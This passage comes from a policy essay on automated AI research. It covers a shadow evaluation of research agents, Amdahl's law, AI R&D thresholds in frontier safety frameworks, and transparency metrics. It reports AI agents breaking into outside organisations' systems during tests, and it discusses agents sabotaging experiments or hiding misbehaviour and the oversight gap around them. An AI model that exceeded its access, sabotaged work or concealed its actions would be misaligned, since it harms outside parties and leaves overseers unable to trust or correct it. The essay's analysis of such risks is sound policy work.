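Narayanan also values the human bottleneck because it gives people points at which to oversee the process. He thinks this balance could break under full recursive self-improvement, where the loop no longer needs people. That substantially qualifies the claim that risk comes mainly from deployment. The claim still holds if a company's internal use of its models counts as deployment, but then slow diffusion offers no protection, because the developer and the user are the same company.

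### A test on unpublished research questions

Much therefore depends on whether AI agents can take over the research that people still do. Automatic scoring can measure how well agents do on narrow tasks, but not how good their open-ended research is. Some developers have sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, but blind review is unreliable. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones.

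*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced an alternative called a shadow evaluation. An AI agent works on the main question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result as if it were a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

The team, which includes Narayanan, used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, from a group that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about whether changes to a language model's weights could separate, measure and control its personality traits. The other, led by Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, was about how to detect, without knowing the correct answers, when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data.

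For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 ran on OpenClaw, agent software that works with models from different companies. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for AI use, further credit for experiments, and access to the open web. It could delegate work to other agents and get feedback from several AI reviewers. The team added the sixth day after both agents submitted drafts that their own reviewers rated below the standard for acceptance.

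The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale of 1 to 6, they gave the personality paper a 2 and the tabular-data paper a 1. The logs showed five recurring failures:

- The agents had poor judgement about what makes research publishable. One chose five personality traits by hand, such as cheerful and verbose, and measured them mainly by counting words from lists. The grader thought this might be circular, because the agent had trained the model on text full of such words.
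- They responded to criticism without creativity. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but the agents mostly added caveats or narrowed their claims.
- They didn't start again when an approach failed. The tabular-data agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no method of the kind it was looking for could work. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy.
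- They used time and money badly. Both left more than half of their AI credit unspent, and one planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.
- They lost track of instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

The agents did much better at engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions about this had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The graders also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers look better. The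 agents dropped attractive claims when experiments failed to support them.

To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, the team gave the tabular-data question to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in OpenAI's Codex software. The agent again ran experiments that were too small and produced nothing new. It had the opposite budget problem, spending its $3,000 in just over two days and leaving little for writing. It improved on the earlier runs by finding and using a dataset with a real shift, whereas Claude had relied mostly on artificial ones.

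### How far the test reaches

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work, had already answered the questions in their own way, and co-wrote the evaluation. One member of the core team had worked on the original tabular-data paper. The core team also acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. To limit the effect of these views, it published the reviews and included collaborators who disagreed. The AI reviewers made similar criticisms, which offers some reassurance, but they might have rejected a good paper too.

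Some of the faults are objective, however, such as treating a few failed attempts as proof that something is impossible.

The test also didn't compare the agents with a human researcher answering the questions in six days. The original researchers worked for months and used far more computing power. The results therefore show that the agents fell short of a conference standard, but not that they did worse than a person would have under the same conditions. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped the agents much, since they left so much of their budgets unused.

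The results may also become outdated quickly. Early trials of Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning produced thinner literature reviews and much worse writing, so the quality of the work depends on how the model is run. The team couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. The team plans to evaluate more papers with Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

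Most importantly, AI progress may not need much open-ended research. Agents already do well when there is a clear score to improve, as in Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the AI as Normal Technology newsletter essay that accompanied the paper, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that agents will speed up measurable work such as making AI systems more efficient, but they don't expect this to cause explosive progress. However, greater efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. It is unclear how much those extra researchers could add if they all had poor judgement.

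### Amdahl's law

Narayanan and Kapoor answer with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If a share p of the work runs s times faster and the rest doesn't change, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI makes the tasks that fill 80% of research time 100 times faster. Those tasks now take 0.8% of the original total time, and the rest still take 20%. The whole job takes 20.8% of the original time, so it runs about 4.8 times faster. Even if the faster tasks took no time, the speed-up could not exceed five. This calculation is known as Amdahl's law, and it is a special case of the formula for compute bottlenecks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

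AI as Normal Technology describes the likely result as a small speed-up, but the size of the speed-up depends on how much of the work stays slow. If AI makes half of the work a hundred times faster, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast. If it does the same for 95% of the work, research goes about 17 times as fast. Even a 4.8-fold speed-up would fit a year of AI progress into two and a half months, which is a large change for anyone who has to test new models before release.

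The shadow evaluations identify some work that agents couldn't yet do in mid-2026, but they don't measure how much of a laboratory's time that work takes. The law also assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but a laboratory could change it, for instance by running many more automated experiments and saving its researchers' judgement for the few results that look promising.

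## What the doubts imply for frontier safety frameworks

AI companies have written most of the rules for managing faster AI research themselves. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties dangerous capability levels to required safeguards. An AI R&D threshold is the level of research automation at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. If a new model crosses it, the company may, for instance, have to tighten security or explain in detail how it has dealt with the main risks. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic also promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. GovAI adds that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

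Companies define the threshold by what AI can do, by how much it speeds up progress, or by both. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has a "High" level, at which a model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, and a "Critical" level, at which AI research is fully automated. One sign of the Critical level is that, for several months, each new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has one level for AI that roughly doubles the 2020–2024 pace of progress, and another for AI that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

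Anthropic's 2025 policy also had two levels. AI reached the lower level if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher level if it compressed two years of progress, at the average 2018–2024 rate, into one. The company put that average at roughly 35-fold growth in effective compute per year, so two years of progress meant growth of about 1,000-fold. Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February and clarified it in April. The test is now whether AI doubles the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, not whether it doubles researchers' productivity.

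The fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's research staff report would be far above a twofold productivity threshold, whereas METR's estimate of the speed-up in capabilities, 1.9, is just below two, though its margin of error extends well above that. If AI assistance explains about 80% of the extra speed, as METR tentatively thinks, AI alone accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7. But METR compared Anthropic with its own recent past rather than with 2018–2024, so its figure isn't directly comparable with the policy's threshold.

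### What the Epoch authors' doubts would change

In the essays discussed here, neither the Epoch authors nor Narayanan and Kapoor say whether companies should have AI R&D thresholds, so what their doubts imply for thresholds mostly has to be inferred. Anson Ho does comment on one detail of a framework in a note to his Epoch AI essay. He says Anthropic's estimate of a threefold yearly gain from post-training, the improvements made after a model's initial training, doesn't look as if it is meant to be taken seriously, because the company gives no reasoning for it.

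If compute limits the pace of research, a model can be an excellent researcher without speeding up progress much. A threshold based on research skill would then trigger too early. One based on measured acceleration, like Anthropic's, would trigger only if progress did speed up, but it would trigger late. If the pace of progress doubled tomorrow and a company needed six months of data to be sure, it would by then have made a year's worth of progress at the old rate. A framework could account for the compute argument by using skill tests as an early warning and measured acceleration to decide when the most expensive safeguards apply.

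A safety framework that took these doubts seriously would also track experiment compute, because these authors expect it to limit the pace of research. A company can increase its experiment compute without buying any chips. If it spends a third of its computing power on experiments and the rest on serving customers, it could triple its experiments almost at once by no longer serving customers. Outsiders can't see a company reassign chips the way they can see it build a data centre. A compute limit would therefore give them more warning only if faster research needed new hardware.

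In their Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett write that ordinary work abilities, such as browsing the internet and operating commercial software, will probably be more important to track than performance on R&D tasks. They are advising AI companies on what will be profitable, so this isn't a proposal for safety policy. It would be poor safety policy if companies took it as a reason to stop testing research skills, given how much AI research they have already automated.

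However, the two kinds of test overlap. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 for AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. It lists abilities that AI would probably need before it could take over most AI research: finishing tasks that take people months, coping with messy tasks with vague goals, and learning new skills on the job. Many office jobs need the same abilities.

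If Erdil and Barnett are right that job losses will change public opinion first, governments would have the time and public support to replace voluntary thresholds with law. The evidence so far gives little reason to count on job losses having that effect first.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their own policy in the last part of their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They think policymakers face a dilemma because measures that might contain a superintelligence could worsen the risks of ordinary AI. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands makes it easier to monitor but concentrates power. Releasing models openly helps competitors and defenders but would be reckless if a model could escape human control.

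"AI as Normal Technology" rejects nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. Examples are licences for developers and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It argues that enforcement would have to become increasingly harsh, because the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. It also argues that nonproliferation creates single points of failure, because if many applications depend on the same model, a flaw in that model affects all of them.

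Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that it can cope with harm from any source. Much of this consists of what they call "no regret" policies, which would help whatever AI turns out to be. These include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems. Other policies, such as encouraging open models, would help if AI is a normal technology but could backfire if it isn't. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course.

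"AI as Normal Technology" doesn't classify AI R&D thresholds as either no-regret policies or nonproliferation, but a threshold looks more like a no-regret policy. It doesn't limit who may build AI, and it gives early warning inside the companies most likely to need it. However, some of the safeguards it triggers, such as guarding a model's weights more closely, do keep capabilities in fewer hands, as nonproliferation aims to do.

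Automated AI research resembles the "AI organizations" that Narayanan and Kapoor warn against, which are large systems of agents that a developer controls and runs in parallel with traditional organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor list these among harmful nonproliferation measures. They object that such designs give AI more autonomy, organisational ability and access to resources, and so increase the risks they are supposed to reduce.

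### Thompson's objection

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) called "AI as Normal Technology" one of the best and wisest pieces he had read about AI, and agreed that the economic data so far fit it. But he asked what would happen if it were wrong and AI began to improve itself, which cars and electricity never did. He thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it can gain dangerous abilities that even its developers didn't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary regulation to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

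Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. The danger there depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of making law.

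They argue that such interventions have serious drawbacks and tend to expand. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it was enforceable only because weapons need enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and rival states can match the best models within months. The US government once restricted encryption software on the grounds that criminals would use it, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

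Kapoor and Narayanan cite automated tools that find security flaws in software as an example of resilience. These tools have been better than people at this for years, and anyone can download them, but defenders used them to make their systems safer. The two researchers don't expect the transition to AI to be painless, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They are also open to modest measures, such as voluntary tests before a model's release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

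By Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria, a company's AI R&D threshold is hardly extraordinary. It is precautionary, but it restricts the company that creates the risk, and it doesn't bypass a legislature because the company adopts it voluntarily. They don't draw this conclusion themselves, since their reply is about cyberattacks and biological weapons, not automated AI research.

They say restrictions gain only a few months because open models are close behind the best closed ones. Toner and colleagues warn, however, that this gap could grow if a company automates its research and keeps its best models to itself. Defenders would then have no access to AI as capable as the strongest system.

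### Agreement about secrecy

Narayanan and Kapoor came closest to addressing this danger in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 Asterisk essay they wrote with Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, and three *AI 2027* authors. The two sides still disagree about whether automated research would cause an explosion, but they all agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and possibly catastrophic, and that governments should watch for it.

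They want information about capability trends, safety incidents and methods of control to reach the public quickly. They would require developers to disclose their safety measures, and they want independent auditors to evaluate models during and at the end of training. They also agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems should not have autonomous control over data centres or technology companies. A developer that let agents run its research with little review would come close to breaking that last rule.

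Governments can't watch for a secret speed-up in AI research unless someone measures its speed and decides in advance what speed is too fast, though none of this supports a particular threshold.

### Why a threshold may be worth having anyway

Ho leans against an explosion, but he gives "something like a 15% chance" to five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year if AI automates AI research. He estimates that progress is currently tenfold a year, so that would be five years of progress in one. His figure is within the 10–40% range that Davidson gives for almost the same event, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ho is sure that progress would speed up somewhat, so he should give a doubling of the pace more than a 15% chance.

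Narayanan and Kapoor would give these numbers little weight. They argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe are personal judgements, because nobody has a set of similar past events or a precise model to base them on. That is a good reason not to base detailed calculations on the 15%, but it applies equally to an estimate near zero.

A threshold based on measured acceleration also places little burden on a company if the doubters are right. If limited compute or poor research judgement holds progress back, the speed-up stays below a factor of two, and the company has to measure it but never has to apply the expensive safeguards.

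Some dangers of automated AI research don't depend on an intelligence explosion. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes an "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking AI-run research needs and how much it gets. Agents may make more mistakes than people, and they produce far more work to check. Anthropic's engineers now merge eight times as much code as in 2024, so if they spent the same time on review, each line would get an eighth of the attention. Unnoticed mistakes in the code that trains or tests the next model could then carry over into that model. Researchers who stop doing hands-on work may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice errors.

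Automated AI research could also concentrate power. If a company needs far fewer researchers, a handful of people could decide which dangerous capabilities to develop, with few colleagues able to object.

Automation could also narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, and companies can monitor them continuously in ways that human employees would not accept. Researchers who no longer do routine work could spend more time checking. A test for twofold acceleration can't show which effect is stronger, because a company could hand most of its research to poorly supervised agents and still speed up by only 30%.

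### Internal use as deployment

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. These incidents made it a practical question whether deployment includes a company's own use of its models, because the agents affected people outside the company even though they weren't working for customers.

These incidents weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI systems have to prove reliable in less important settings before anyone trusts them with more important ones, because the tests themselves caused harm. But the harm was far from catastrophic, and both companies tightened their controls afterwards, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to learn.

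Toner and colleagues report that companies often use new models in their research before releasing them, so a safety test just before release could come too late. They want companies to develop rules that explicitly cover internal use. They also warn that the EU's AI Act may not apply to internal use outside the EU.

### The case against thresholds

The shadow evaluations suggest that a threshold based on coding skill could cause a false alarm by triggering long before AI could run a research programme. If that happened repeatedly, people would stop taking the threshold seriously.

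It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for replacing entry-level researchers, but it said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

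Safeguards take staff and computing power away from other work, and a company that slows down alone may fall behind less careful rivals. Companies can also benefit from alarm, because claiming to be close to self-improving AI makes their models look powerful. Toner and colleagues note that companies may share information selectively to attract investors.

Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with which risks get attention. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, job losses, inequality and mass surveillance matter far more than catastrophic misalignment, which they call a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show it to be zero. Because regulators have limited time, this argument is a good reason to keep thresholds easy to administer and make AI companies pay for them. It is a weaker reason to abandon thresholds, because audits and disclosure rules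 would also help with present harms.

### Measures that both sides could accept

Participants in the July 2025 workshop disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion is, but broadly agreed that one is possible and that preparation should start now. Kapoor took part in the discussions, and an author of *AI 2027* helped write the report. The participants were most interested in transparency. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that would make AI research easier for outsiders to follow. The table shows six of them, followed by one from the workshop report.

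| What to measure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| How a company divides its computing power between activities | Whether it is moving chips into AI-run research |
| The yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance | Whether software progress is speeding up |
| How researchers spend their time | How much checking people still do |
| The share of AI-produced work with defects, by level of review | How many errors get past human reviewers |
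| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Whether agents sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour |
| The actions AI may take without human approval | How much control the company has handed over |
| The gap between internal and released models | How far a company's own AI is ahead of what the public can use |

Chan and colleagues think lists of permitted actions and records of researchers' time are good places to start, while tracking defects would take the most effort. Some of the figures are commercially sensitive, so they suggest that companies report them to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Toner and colleagues caution that strict legal duties could backfire if lawyers stop companies from sharing information informally. They also recommend whistleblower protection for employees who report dangerous but legal conduct, since most laws protect only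 those who report something illegal.

Independent reviewers could check the figures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, includes a section on external review of the company's risk reports. The value of these reviews depends on how much reviewers can see and publish, as the redactions in METR's assessment showed.

Better data may not end the argument about an intelligence explosion. Toner and colleagues found that each side can explain away evidence against it. When AI takes over more tasks, one side sees the start of faster progress and the other sees the easy tasks running out. But a company can notice that its reviewers are missing more errors than they did a year ago without settling that dispute.
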